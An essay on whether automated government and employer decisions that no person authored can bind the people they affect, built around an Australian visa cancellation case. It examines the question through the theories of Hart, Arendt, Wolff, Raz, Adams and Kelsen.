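# Obedience to automated decisions that have no identifiable author

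## What it means to obey an output that nobody wrote

Public offices, employers and insurers now act on many decisions that no person made in the particular case. A computer program produces an output about the case, such as a score, a classification, a letter or a cancellation, and the staff who pass it on often have no power to change it. Whether people ought to obey such decisions is partly a question for political philosophers, who have long asked when one person's order gives another a duty, and partly one for administrative law, which determines who is responsible for an official act. The central question is whether an output can give the people it concerns a duty to obey or can only force them to comply.

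### The case of Mr D

In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, described a complaint from a foreign citizen he calls Mr D, who was living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs had refused Mr D a protection visa, and he had gone to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide such matters afresh. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and sent his application back for reconsideration. Three months later another division, which was dealing with his wife's case, noted that it had no jurisdiction over his because the first division had already decided it.

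Mr D had won, but the department recorded the later ruling only as a finding of "no jurisdiction" and left out the reason. In October 2023 that entry set off an automatic process that cancelled his bridging visa, the temporary visa that covered him while the department considered his claim. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Migration Legislation Amendment (2016 Measures No. 5) Regulation 2016* (2016), a bridging visa ends 35 days after the tribunal finds that someone did not lawfully apply for review. If the tribunal sends the case back, the end date depends on the reconsideration. Mr D's case had gone back, but the system treated him as if he had never lawfully applied for review.

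His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's ruling and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply for one. He did, and it rejected the application, saying he had no valid protection claim still open. This was wrong in fact and in law. He applied again, and the department answered that his application was invalid because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The Ombudsman observed that this was true but unreasonable, since the department had all the information it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful and had not checked it. Meanwhile his employer had suspended him. The department replied to his complaints that a decision on an application "cannot be reviewed", and it told him to stop sending new ones. A third application succeeded. By then the family had gone without its only income for over two months.

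The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and made six recommendations. *Ombudsman calls for safeguards after unlawful visa cancellation* (*The Indian Sun*, 2025) reports that the department accepted them all and apologised. But the two sides never quite agreed on what had happened. The Ombudsman wrote of a "cancellation" and an "unlawful decision", while the department wrote of an "administrative error" that led to the visa "ceasing". If a visa ceases under a regulation, nobody has decided to end it, so it is hard to ask anyone to reconsider.

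### Forced, or bound?

Three questions about Mr D are easy to confuse: whether the cancellation forced him out of work, whether it gave him a duty to accept it, and who could have changed it.

The best-known statement of the difference between force and duty is in H. L. A. Hart's *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* (1961), a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. When a gunman threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money, Hart observes, we would say that the victim "was obliged" to pay, but it would be wrong to say that he "had an obligation" to. Saying he "was obliged" is mostly about his beliefs and motives, since he paid to avoid the serious harm he expected. Saying he "had an obligation" places him under a rule that a group treats as a standard of conduct, and this can be true of someone who fears nothing. For example, a man may have an obligation to report for military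 service even though he has bribed the police and will never be punished for staying at home.

The cancellation certainly forced Mr D, since losing a family's sole income is a serious harm. It did so by changing his legal position, and other people then acted on the change. His employer suspended him, and officers at the department turned away two applications, one of them expressly because the cancellation still stood. Nobody threatened him, and the output contained no instruction that he could have defied. If anybody *obeyed* the output, it was the employer and the officers.

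Whether Mr D had a duty to accept the output is a harder question. He may have had one even though it was mistaken, because people often have a duty to follow a mistaken ruling until someone corrects it. A footballer whom the referee wrongly sends off, for example, still has to leave the pitch. In law, much depends on the kind of mistake. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court of Australia dealt with a review tribunal that had upheld the cancellation of a visa without considering the holder's request for an adjournment, and had then reconsidered its own decision. Two of the judges wrote that a decision involving "jurisdictional error" is in law "no decision at all" (quoted by a speaker in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *Finality of administrative decisions*). A decision-maker makes such an error by breaching a condition of the power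 that a statute confers. The court used the phrase again in 2024, according to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2024).

On that basis the cancellation probably bound nobody, and the department went too far in replying that no one could review a decision once it was made. But another law firm, Clayton Utz, warns in *What people think Bhardwaj means* that the result depends on the statute, that not every error is jurisdictional, and that the original decision-maker is not always the one to say that such an error exists.

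### Authority, obedience and compliance

*Authority* is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to comply. Philosophers distinguish this from *de facto* authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them believe it has that right. The department had de facto authority over Mr D's employer, but the mistake puts in doubt whether it had authority in the full sense in this instance.

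*Compliance* is doing what someone or something demands for any reason, including fear, habit or the lack of an alternative. *Obedience* is narrower. It means doing what is demanded because it is demanded, whether or not one agrees. *Legal Obligation and Authority* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who described it as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road only because she has noticed a camera complies without obeying. She obeys if she stops because the light is red, even though she can see that nothing is coming.

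The obedient driver has what philosophers call a *content-independent reason*, one that comes from the fact that the law requires the act and not from the act's merits. If the legislature had set the speed limit at 60 miles an hour instead of 55, she would have had the same sort of reason to keep to 60. The political theorist George Klosko traces the idea back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a command in *Leviathan* as an instruction given "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". That definition requires someone whose will is the reason to obey, and an automated output has no obvious person in that role.

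A superior's order works in the same way, within limits. Joseph Raz argues that such an order gives the subordinate a reason to act and also requires her to set aside certain reasons of her own. An employee who thinks a different task would be more efficient has to set that view aside when her manager decides otherwise. But the order might not require her to ignore the fact that a task is dangerous or immoral. A doctor's advice, by contrast, gives the patient a reason to *believe* something about her health, and a patient who ignores it may be foolish but has not disobeyed anyone. Hobbes called such advice "counsel", which comes with reasons attached.

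Automated outputs can shift between advice and orders. A risk score on a caseworker's screen looks like a doctor's advice, because she may weigh it with other evidence. Once her employer forbids her to depart from the score, she has to treat it as an order, even though the program works as before and nobody has looked at the case. Much of the difficulty lies in this change, which a line in a staff manual may bring about.

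An *author*, finally, is a person or body that made an output or adopted it, and whom others can ask to answer for it. A manager who signs a letter that a program drafted is its author. A red light also has an author, the road authority that installed it, sets its timing and can receive complaints. Legislators sometimes arrange the adoption in advance. Under section 495A of Australia's Migration Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), the Minister may arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and the law then treats the Minister as having made them. Lawyers call this *attribution*. The Ombudsman does not say whether section 495A covered Mr D's visa, and even where the section applies, a minister who has never heard of a case may not be the decision's author in any sense that would help the person concerned.

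### Before, at and after the decision

Who could have changed the result depends on the powers that people hold at different moments.

A *human in the loop* is a person who must look at or approve an output before it takes effect. There was none in Mr D's case, and the record entry led straight to the cancellation. Home Affairs later told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that it had used computer-assisted processing for more than 20 years, including to grant visas, but that an officer always makes the decision to refuse one. That assurance does not cover a process that ends a visa the department has already granted. Elsewhere in the Australian government, the law did require a human in the loop. Job seekers nevertheless lost their income support automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's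 *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Parliament had changed the law so that officials had to consider individual circumstances before they cancelled a payment, but, as IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports, the two agencies responsible had not updated their systems.

An *override* is the power of an official or employee to replace an output with their own decision. They can use it while handling the case, without waiting for the affected person to object. Someone may be required to review an output without having the power to change it. GovTech Review's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman's IAT probe* (2026) lists concerns about Australia's aged care assessment tool, including whether human reviewers may override it at all. In Mr D's case, the officers had the tribunal's ruling, and the Ombudsman thought they should have checked it and revoked the cancellation.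 They seem to have had the power to do so but not used it.

Legislators can also tightly limit the power to override an automated decision. Under section 495B of the Migration Act, the Minister may replace a computer's decision with a more favourable one only if a certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly, and has no duty to consider doing so. The Minister could not use this power if the program ran as its designers intended but relied on a false record, which is the kind of error that cost Mr D his job.

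In an *appeal*, someone reviews a decision at the affected person's request and changes it if it is wrong. Mr D appealed successfully against the original refusal, but he found no way to appeal the cancellation. The people who received his complaints told him that review was impossible. His new applications were not appeals, since they left the cancellation in place, and one failed because of it. Compensation is not an appeal either, because it pays for a result without changing it. The department also left Mr D to find the compensation scheme on its website. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) names Home Affairs as one of four agencies that handled such schemes unfairly and unreasonably.

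Even a fair appeal begins only after the harm has begun. An officer could have spared the family the whole episode by comparing the entry with the ruling in October 2023, or shortened it by revoking the cancellation after reading the lawyer's letter.

### Obedience that leads back to nobody

One can trace most obedience to a person or a reason. A soldier can name the officer who gave the order, and a driver can find the road authority or at least work out why junctions need lights. *Irreducible obedience* is obedience that one cannot trace to any person's order or to reasons that one could challenge. Both must be missing, because one can protest to the person who gives an unexplained order, and a rule of unknown origin may still rest on reasons that one can examine and reject.

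Mr D's case falls just short of that test. The regulation has an author, since the Governor-General made it on 10 November 2016 and the immigration minister, Peter Dutton, signed it. It also has a stated condition, which Mr D did not meet and could show that he did not meet. But nobody wrote the application of the rule to him. For two months the officers who dealt with him treated that application as a fact they could neither question nor explain, which made it irreducible in practice even though it could be traced on paper. An output would come closer to meeting the test if the system's operators could not say which consideration had produced it. The main views differ on whether any output can fully meet the test, or whether there is always an office somewhere that ought to answer for it.

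In *TLOC* (2025), the linguist Agustín Startari uses almost the same phrase in a technical sense. It refers to his claim that when a language model's output appears to comply with a condition, nobody can verify whether the model evaluated that condition before producing the output. He is writing about the obedience of models, not of the people who receive their outputs.

There are four main answers to whether an output that nobody wrote can bind people. The first is that an order needs someone to give it, so an output without an author can force people to comply but can never give them a duty to do so. The second is that rules without an author can bind, as customs do, if people accept them as a common standard. The third, which many lawyers would give, is that the office or company using the system is always the author of its outputs. The fourth treats authorship as secondary and holds that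 an output binds only while the people it affects can challenge it before someone with the power to change it.

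## The view that an order needs someone who gives it

On the first of these views, to obey is to let someone else's will decide what one does, so obedience requires another person or a group acting together. A flood can force a family out of its house, but the family does not obey the flood. Similarly, a program that ends a man's visa can change his life as much as a judge could, but if nobody gave the order, he has nobody to obey and may avoid the decision's effects if he can.

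On this view, the program's output would have had no authority even if it had been right about Mr D, because being right does not entitle anyone to direct other people. A neighbour may know exactly how a family should repair its roof and still have no right to order the repair. Several philosophers have made parts of this argument, though some also held views that are hard to reconcile with its conclusion.

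### Arendt: rule by Nobody

The best-known phrase comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" in *On Violence* (1969). She recalled that the Greeks classified governments by whether one person, a few, the best or the many ruled. To these she added bureaucracy, an intricate system of offices in which nobody can be held responsible. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical form of all, because people have no one left to ask for an account. She also wrote in The New York Review of Books that in a fully developed bureaucracy there is nobody to argue with or bring a grievance to, and called the result "a tyranny without a tyrant". This resembles Mr D's situation, since the department told him that no one could review the decision.

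But Arendt was describing offices full of people, and her complaint was that none of them answered for what they did together. She did not claim that such offices cannot give valid orders. A few pages later she writes that authority can belong to an office as well as to a person, and that its mark is unquestioning recognition by those asked to obey. She notes that a priest can grant valid absolution even when drunk. "Rule by Nobody" implies that an automated decision is not binding only if we add a premise that Arendt does not supply, that whoever cannot be called to account cannot impose a duty.

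Her other contribution comes from *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 address that *The Montréal Review* republished in 2023. Nazi officials on trial, including Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, had pleaded that every organisation demands obedience. Arendt answered that "an adult consents where a child obeys". In her view, an adult who is said to obey a leader or a law is really supporting it, and the leader would be helpless without that support, whereas a child or a slave who refuses to cooperate becomes helpless himself. She concluded that we should ask the defendants why they supported the regime, and that if one of them says he was only a cog, the court can ask why he became or remained one.

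Taken strictly, Arendt's argument undercuts the first view. If no adult obeys in political matters, then no adult obeys a minister either, and it makes no difference to obedience whether an output has an author. But the argument does affect the position of the staff. A caseworker who passes on an output she may not change is supporting the system, and she cannot excuse herself by saying that nobody wrote it. The people the output concerns are in a different position. The department did not need Mr D's cooperation to cancel his visa, so he had no support to withdraw. Arendt foresaw an extreme version of this in *On Violence*, where she wrote that every government so far, however brutal, had needed helpers, and that only robot soldiers could change that.

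*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) applies her work to algorithms but raises a different concern, that automated decisions may crowd out occasions for people to meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide together. That would be a reason to limit such decisions whether or not they bind anyone.

### Wolff: doing it because someone says so

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff defines obedience as doing what a person says *because* that person says it. He uses this definition to separate authority from power and persuasion. He illustrates power with an armed thief, much like Hart's gunman. A man who cheats on his taxes, by contrast, still acknowledges the government's authority, since nobody would speak of "cheating" a thief. If a command persuades a person that he ought to do the thing anyway, Wolff argues, he is not obeying, because a friend or his own conscience could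 have reminded him just as well. The duty to obey is therefore owed to the person who commands, because of who that person is, which is why Wolff writes that "authority resides in persons".

Someone who receives an authorless output may comply because he fears the consequences, which is a response to power, or because the information in it convinces him, which is a response to evidence. His reason cannot be that a person entitled to direct him told him to, since no such person did. On this definition, irreducible obedience is a contradiction in terms, and what people call by that name is compliance they have mistaken for obedience. Wolff also suggests why they make the mistake. Most authority today attaches to official positions, and we become conditioned to respond to "printed forms and badges", so a form printed by a computer can prompt the same response.

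This is the neatest form of the argument, but it leaves two gaps. First, even if the definition of "obey" shows that nobody obeys an output, it does not show that only a person's command can create similar duties. Second, Wolff did not think that commands with authors bind people either. He held that each of us has a duty to be the author of our own decisions. According to Knowles's *The Domain of Authority* (2007), he concluded that someone who fulfils this duty will deny having any obligation to obey the law simply because it is the law. For Wolff, an author is necessary for authority but is not enough. Anyone who claims that the minister's letter binds while the program's does not has to explain why the minister's does.

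Knowles, who defends authority against Wolff, points out that one person's authority over another is always limited to certain matters. He borrows an example from John Locke, in which a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but not to hand over a penny of his money. Knowles argues that when there is real doubt whether a commander has stayed within the limits, the order cannot cut off debate. This strengthens the case against authorless outputs, because one has to know whose order it is to find out whether it is within that person's powers.

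### Darwall and Adams: who may make a demand

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that a demand differs from other reasons because one person addresses it to another. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she might point out that he is causing pain, which is a reason to move that anyone could have given him. Or she might demand that he get off her foot. The demand gives him a reason only if she is entitled to make it, and it makes him answerable to her if he ignores it. An expert's superior knowledge does not create that relation. A client who ignores a financial adviser's advice about his savings does not wrong the adviser, even if the adviser knows better.

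Darwall mainly describes how the person who receives a demand is accountable to the person who makes it. The idea that those who give orders must also answer for them is clearer in N. P. Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*. For Adams, a commander expresses an intention to bind someone, and the command succeeds only if that person recognises the intention. A police officer who raises a hand commands drivers to stop, whereas a pedestrian who steps into a crossing gives them a duty to stop without commanding them.

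An output can create duties without commanding anything, as the pedestrian does. An automatic fire alarm has no will, but people in the building should still leave when it sounds, because there may be a fire and others may have to risk their lives to rescue them. Defenders of the first view can accept this, because the duty comes from the danger and lapses if everyone knows that the alarm is faulty. An order from a fire officer is different, because people may have to follow it even when they think there is no fire.

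Adams sets four conditions for a command to carry genuine authority. The person commanded must already have a duty weighty enough to override her right to decide for herself. She must be more likely to fulfil it by following the commands than by relying on her own judgement. The commander must understand and accept the responsibility of commanding. The commander must also be trustworthy, which means competent and committed to the right reasons. Adams imagines two friends on a remote trail who find badly injured hikers. If one friend is a doctor, the other has to do as she says, because lives are at stake and the doctor knows what to do, takes responsibility and means well. If the doctor mainly wants to study hiking injuries, her friend should treat what she says only as information.

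A good program might meet the first two conditions. Critics of Joseph Raz's theory have objected that it would give authority to "reliable computers", since Raz ties authority largely to whether people would do better by following someone's directives than by deciding for themselves. Adams takes the objection seriously but does not ask how a program would fare under the other conditions. The programs that offices use to process visas, at least, seem to fail the third, because they accept no responsibility for what follows from their outputs. A person might still have good reason to go along with such a program. Adams says people should likewise follow a government's sound rules on storing industrial chemicals, even if that government has no authority, because the rules are a good guide to safe storage.

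Adams's account of institutions complicates this conclusion. An official's orders can bind even if she is not trustworthy, because her authority comes from the institution as a whole, and the institution has to meet the conditions. Its rules and its ways of holding people to account can take the place of an individual's good character. Adams considers an official who stamps an order by accident. The order can still count as the institution's, because the institution's rules determine what it intends, whatever the official had in mind. But if an accidental stamp can issue a valid order, it is hard to see why a program could not, provided that the institution stands behind the result. Adams's theory therefore rules out commands that no one takes responsibility for, which is a much smaller class than commands that no one wrote.

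Mr D's cancellation may belong to that smaller class. The department kept enforcing it without checking whether it was lawful, and so had arguably not accepted responsibility for it, though the department's later apology suggests that it could have done so all along.

### A chain that ends in a human being

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, apply a version of the first view to governments. They do not rely on the claim that people judge better than machines, a question they leave open. They also grant that officials can log a program's outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance, which makes the program "answerable". Accountability, in their sense, requires more, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

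1. Authority to govern is legitimate only if someone bears responsibility for using it, and others can punish, remove or overrule that person.
2. To bear this responsibility, a person must be part of an unbroken chain of authorisation that leads back to the people whom the government represents. In a parliamentary system the chain runs from the civil servant to the minister, to parliament and to the voters.
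3. Authorisation is a relation between human beings, so a chain that ends in a program does not lead to anyone.
4. In some decisions it is not enough for human beings to have set up the process, and one of them must take part in the deciding. These are decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully spell out in advance.

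They conclude that governments cannot legitimately delegate decisions of this kind, which they call the "Non-Delegable Core", however good the programs become. They add that finding a responsible human being is not enough, because the chain has to pass through the right body. For example, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern AI systems in those services.

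Engin and colleagues answer three objections. One is that if people write the rules, decisions under the rules are already human decisions. They reply that in these cases no one can specify the right answer in advance, so writing the rule does not amount to making the decision. Another is that one AI system could check another. They reply that this only makes the chain longer, because the checking system cannot bear responsibility either. The one they consider strongest is that a well-designed program may be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this as a real gain, but say that it improves the outputs without settling who is responsible for them.

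The reply to the first objection does not cover every case it is meant to cover. A decision belongs to the core if it meets any one of the four criteria, but only the last concerns matters that no one can specify in advance. The rule that ended Mr D's visa was quite specific, with its fixed 35 days. Cancelling a visa is plainly an exercise of coercive power, so it should belong to the core, but the reply does not explain why the people who wrote such a precise rule did not also author its application. The better explanation in his case is that someone had to check that the tribunal's finding was of the right kind, and nobody did.

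The argument depends most on its third premise, which Engin and colleagues do little to defend. They cite Hart's *The Concept of Law*, which is better known for denying that law consists of one person's orders to another. They first write that "a human agent or institution" may bear responsibility, and then that the agent must be human. If an institution is enough, a department could adopt all its program's outputs and keep the chain intact. If not, the argument needs a reason why the minister's general responsibility for the department does not count.

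Finally, this argument is about when governments act legitimately, not what individuals owe them. It implies that Mr D had no duty to accept the cancellation only if illegitimate decisions create no duty to obey, which Adams would accept but many lawyers would not. The chain would also have to be different for employers, since they have no voters. Adams suggests that an employer's authority rests on the contract, in which the employee agrees to take certain instructions.

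### Customs, old statutes and committees

The view that only a person or group can bind others does not easily explain rules that seem to bind although nobody ordered them, most obviously customs. Nobody decreed that people should queue, yet someone who pushes in still does something wrong. Wolff's remarks on tradition offer a partial answer. He writes that the fact that people have always submitted to kings explains why they believe kings have authority, but does not show that they are right. A defender of the view can similarly say that nobody obeys the custom of queuing, and that people instead owe it to the others in the queue, who are waiting their turn and relying on everyone else to do the same. This argument works well for queues but is less convincing for customary law. Courts there impose duties that people may have had no part in creating, and the defender has to say that the duty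 really comes from the court or from the legislature that leaves the custom in place.

Statutes by dead legislators raise a similar problem. If a law binds because certain people commanded it, it should lose its force when they die, or at least when nobody remembers them. The usual reply is that someone living can still repeal the law or answer for it. Arendt gives this reply some support. She distinguishes personal guilt, which belongs only to those who did the deed, from political responsibility, which every government takes on for what its predecessors did. She recalls Napoleon saying that he would assume responsibility for everything France had done since Louis the Saint. She also holds that a people's continuing support keeps its laws in force. Hart argues instead that old laws have force because people accept a rule that gives it to them.

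But if the power to repeal is enough to make someone an author, the reply applies too widely. The head of a department can presumably switch off its computer system. If that made her the author of everything the system produces, almost every output would have an author, including the one that cancelled Mr D's visa. Defenders of the first view need a stricter test, perhaps that someone must know of the rule and endorse it, as parliament does when it debates whether to amend an old act. That would explain why the regulation had an author and its application to Mr D had none until somebody looked at it. But it would also mean that forgotten statutes do not bind, which few lawyers would accept.

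Committees pose another problem for this view, because they can reach decisions that most of their members oppose. Suppose a panel of three grants a licence only if the applicant is qualified and the building is safe. One member thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the applicant is qualified, and the third thinks only the building is safe. If the panel votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, so the panel has to grant the licence although two of its members would refuse it. The natural reply is that the decision still has authors, because the members knew the procedure, took part in it and can explain the result. This is a good reply, but it implies that an author only has to adopt a result, not want it. The panel then differs from a minister who adopts a program's outputs in advance only in having looked at the case.

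### What the recipient owes

On this view, an authorless output gives its recipient no duty to do anything, and he wrongs nobody if he ignores it or tries to get around it. He still has any duties that he had anyway. If an automated notice correctly states that a woman owes tax, she has to pay because the tax law requires it, not because of the notice. If the notice is wrong, she owes nothing. Wolff lists other good reasons for going along with a government that lacks authority: defiance may do more harm than submission, the command may have good effects, or complying may simply be prudent.

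Prudence will often decide whether a person complies. Mr D could have told his employer that the cancellation had no authority, and he would still have been out of work. On this view, such a penalty is a use of force that needs its own justification, and the people who carry it out are its authors even if nobody wrote the output. They can be asked why they treated the output as settled. By contrast, an employee whose manager has told her to follow a program's scores may have a duty to follow them, within the limits of her contract, but she owes that duty to her employer, who gave the order.

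The view is harder to accept when the output is favourable. Adams describes authority as a power to change what another person may do and what others owe her, and granting a visa does this as surely as cancelling one. If a program cannot take away a right because nobody stands behind its output, it should not be able to grant one either. Yet travellers would not expect that a visa might be worthless because a Home Affairs computer granted it. An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich faced a similar problem when a court held that a favourable computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision.

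## The view that rules can bind without an author

On this view, whether Pintarich's letter has legal effect depends on whether an accepted rule gives letters of that kind legal effect, not on whether anyone at the tax office had made up their mind about him. Similarly, at tennis tournaments with electronic line-calling, a player whose ball is called out loses the point even though no line judge made the decision, because the tournament's rules make the system's call count.

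Three separate arguments support the view that rules can bind without an author. H. L. A. Hart and Hans Kelsen denied that laws owe their force to anyone's will. Joseph Raz argued that authority depends on whether people do better by following it, a condition that a reliable program might meet. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram welcome the absence of an author, because nobody then depends on an official's will. Only Sparks and Jayaram were writing about automated decisions, so the other two arguments need some adapting.

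### Laws that outlast their makers

Hart and Kelsen both argued against John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist. Austin held that every law is a command, meaning a wish backed by the power to harm those who ignore it. He thought a country's laws were the commands of its sovereign, whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. If Austin was right, an output that nobody commanded could not be law.

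In *The Concept of Law*, Hart replies by considering what happens when the sovereign dies. If people have obeyed King Rex for years and his eldest son succeeds him, nobody yet has a habit of obeying the son, so on Austin's theory the son's first decree is not law. But people would treat it as law at once, because they accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. Old statutes raise the same difficulty. Hart mentions a woman whom an English court convicted in 1944 under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, long after everyone who voted for it had died. Hobbes and later Austin had argued that the present sovereign tacitly commands whatever old laws it leaves in place. Hart found this implausible, since a legislator who has never heard of an act can hardly want people to obey it.

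Hart replaced the sovereign with a *rule of recognition*, the rule by which officials identify the laws of their system, such as "whatever Parliament enacts is law". It exists because officials follow it and criticise one another for departing from it, even if nobody ever commanded it.

Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, reached a similar conclusion by asking what makes a command binding. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) he objected that Austin had confused commands with binding commands. He used the example of a bandit, as Hart later used a gunman, to show that a command backed by force may still not be binding. For Kelsen, a command binds only if some norm authorises the person who gives it. A child ought to go to school because his father says so only if children ought to obey their fathers, and that norm in turn depends on another norm. The series ends in a "basic norm", which people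 presuppose when they treat the system as binding.

Engin and colleagues want the chain behind a decision to end in human beings, whereas Kelsen's chain ends in a norm, so a program would less obviously break it. Kelsen also denied that a law needs a real will behind it. Legislators often vote for bills they have not read, and a contract still binds a party who has stopped wanting it. A law is therefore a command only in a figurative sense.

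By this reasoning a legislature could give a program's outputs legal effect directly, whereas section 495A treats a minister as having made them. Kelsen wrote about norms that authorise individuals, but his reasons for dispensing with the will seem to apply to programs too. He would still ask which norm authorised the output. It is hard to find one in Mr D's case, since the tribunal never made the finding that the regulation required. On this view Mr D's complaint would be that the output broke the rules, and the lack of an author would not matter.

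Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, apply the argument to a law drafted by a chatbot. In November 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted an act whose text came from ChatGPT. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had entered a 49-word prompt and received the complete draft within seconds. He kept its origin secret until the act had passed because he expected the council to refuse to vote on it otherwise. Rosário meant to make a law, but nobody had chosen what its sentences would say. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text can be law without any intention behind it, provided that the relevant community uses it as law. They draw on the Swedish jurist Karl Olivecrona, who called laws "independent imperatives". A command passes between particular people, usually in each other's presence, but a statute influences its readers once legislators have followed the procedure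 and attached the label "law".

The Porto Alegre act is a weaker example than it first appears, because the councillors who voted for the text are its authors in the sense that matters here, even though none of them wrote it. Hart's example is limited in a similar way, because a living judge and jury applied the Witchcraft Act to the woman in 1944 and could have acquitted her. Her case shows that a rule can outlive its authors, but not that it can bind someone when nobody has applied it. Hart thought that rules cannot settle every case on their own, because someone has to judge whether an unforeseen case falls under them. Line-calling avoids this problem because the only question is where the ball landed.

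Even a valid rule may not create a moral duty. Hart insisted that a law can be valid and still too wicked to obey. He also thought a legal system can exist when only its officials accept the rule of recognition and everyone else merely complies. If Australian officials came to accept that the computer record settles who holds a visa, that would be the law even for visa holders who had never accepted it. Kelsen gives no answer to someone who asks why they should presuppose the basic norm. Olivecrona's account is psychological, so it may explain why Mr D's employer felt unable to ignore the cancellation, but not whether the employer ought to have complied with it.

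### Raz: doing better by following

Unlike Hart and Kelsen, Raz offers a test of when people ought to do as an authority directs. In *The Problem of Authority* he asks how anyone can be justified in subjecting his will to someone else's. His answer is the *service conception*, which holds that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021) sets out its parts in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Suppose a council officer handles applications for disabled parking permits, and a program reads the medical forms and answers yes or no.

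According to the *dependence thesis*, a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives it. For the officer, these include how far the applicant can walk and what the scheme requires. If the contractor has tuned the program to refuse a fixed share of applicants to save money, the program's decisions fail this test, even though some of the refusals will be correct.

The theory centres on the *normal justification thesis*, which holds that the program has authority over the officer if she would act on those reasons better by accepting its answers as binding than by judging each application herself. Its authority can therefore vary from person to person, so the program might have authority over a clerk but not over a specialist in walking disorders at the next desk, if she would do better than the program.

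The *independence condition* excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. An officer has little claim to decide other people's permits in her own way, so permit decisions easily meet the condition. A program that chose people's spouses would not meet it, even if it chose well.

According to the *pre-emption thesis*, the reasons an order sets aside are the ones it was meant to reflect. If the program has already taken the applicant's arthritis into account, an officer who cites it again to justify approval counts it twice. Raz compares an authority's order to a court's judgment, after which the parties cannot argue the same case again.

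The officer should therefore follow some answers that are wrong, since she loses the benefit of the program's accuracy if she keeps redoing its work. But Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and is out by thousands, nobody can tell without doing the sum again, whereas anyone can see that a total ending in a fraction is wrong. He allowed that an authority's power might not extend to clear mistakes, because people can spot them without redoing the work. The mistake in Mr D's case was clear in this sense.

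Raz's theory fits programs badly in one respect. He says that people who exercise authority impose duties "simply by expressing an intention to do so", as Placani quotes him, and a program has no intention to express. Anyone applying his theory to a program's outputs has to keep the tests but drop the assumption that a person issues the directive.

### When overriding helps

Whether the officer does better by following the program is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the program decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The officer reverses 100 of its decisions, correcting 40 mistakes and introducing 60 new ones. The number of errors rises from 100 to 120.

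More generally, if the program makes *E* errors and the officer overrides *n* answers, of which *k* were wrong, the number of errors afterwards is *E* − *k* + (*n* − *k*), or *E* + *n* − 2*k*. Overriding therefore reduces errors only when *k* is more than half of *n*, meaning that more than half of the overrides are right.

| What the officer does | Overrides | Right | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
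| Follows every answer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | about 10 | about 180 |
| Overrides as in the example | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Breaks even | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides more accurately | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Overrides only with new evidence | 20 | 18 | 84 |

The officer in the example is competent. One in ten of the program's answers is wrong, so if she chose which ones to overrule at random, she would be right about 10 times in 100. She is right four times as often as that, but her decisions still make the results worse overall.

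But she could also override only when she has a document that the program never received. Suppose she had such a document in 20 of her 100 overrides and was right in 18 of those, but was right in only 22 of the other 80. This policy would leave 84 errors, fewer than either following every answer or overriding whenever she disagrees. Travis Quigley makes a related objection to Raz's account of the state, arguing that an automatic but defeasible habit of obeying is likely to lead to better results than deference that excludes one's own judgement. Raz could reply that the program's authority never covered facts it could not take into account. On either account, the officer should act on the document.

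The sum also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that all her overrides turn refusals into permits, and that wrongly refusing a disabled person is three times as bad as giving a permit to someone who does not need one. Her 40 corrections then prevent 120 units of harm, while her 60 mistakes cause 60. She should keep overriding, even though the number of errors rises. With those weights, her overrides reduce harm as long as she is right more than a quarter of the time.

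### Good reasons to follow, and a duty to obey

If the program passes all of Raz's tests, the officer would be wise to treat its answers as settled. That would not entitle anyone to her obedience, just as giving good advice does not entitle Darwall's financial adviser to have his client follow it. Raz's defenders can fairly reply that she already has a duty to treat applicants correctly, so if the program is better at this than she is, she fails them by acting on a hunch. But she owes that duty to the applicants and the council, and the program only helps her fulfil it.

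The reply does much less to explain why an applicant should accept the answer. If the program wrongly refuses a disabled man, treating the refusal as correct would not help him act on any of his own reasons. He may have a reason to respect a fair scheme that other people also rely on, but that reason depends on the scheme, not on the program's accuracy.

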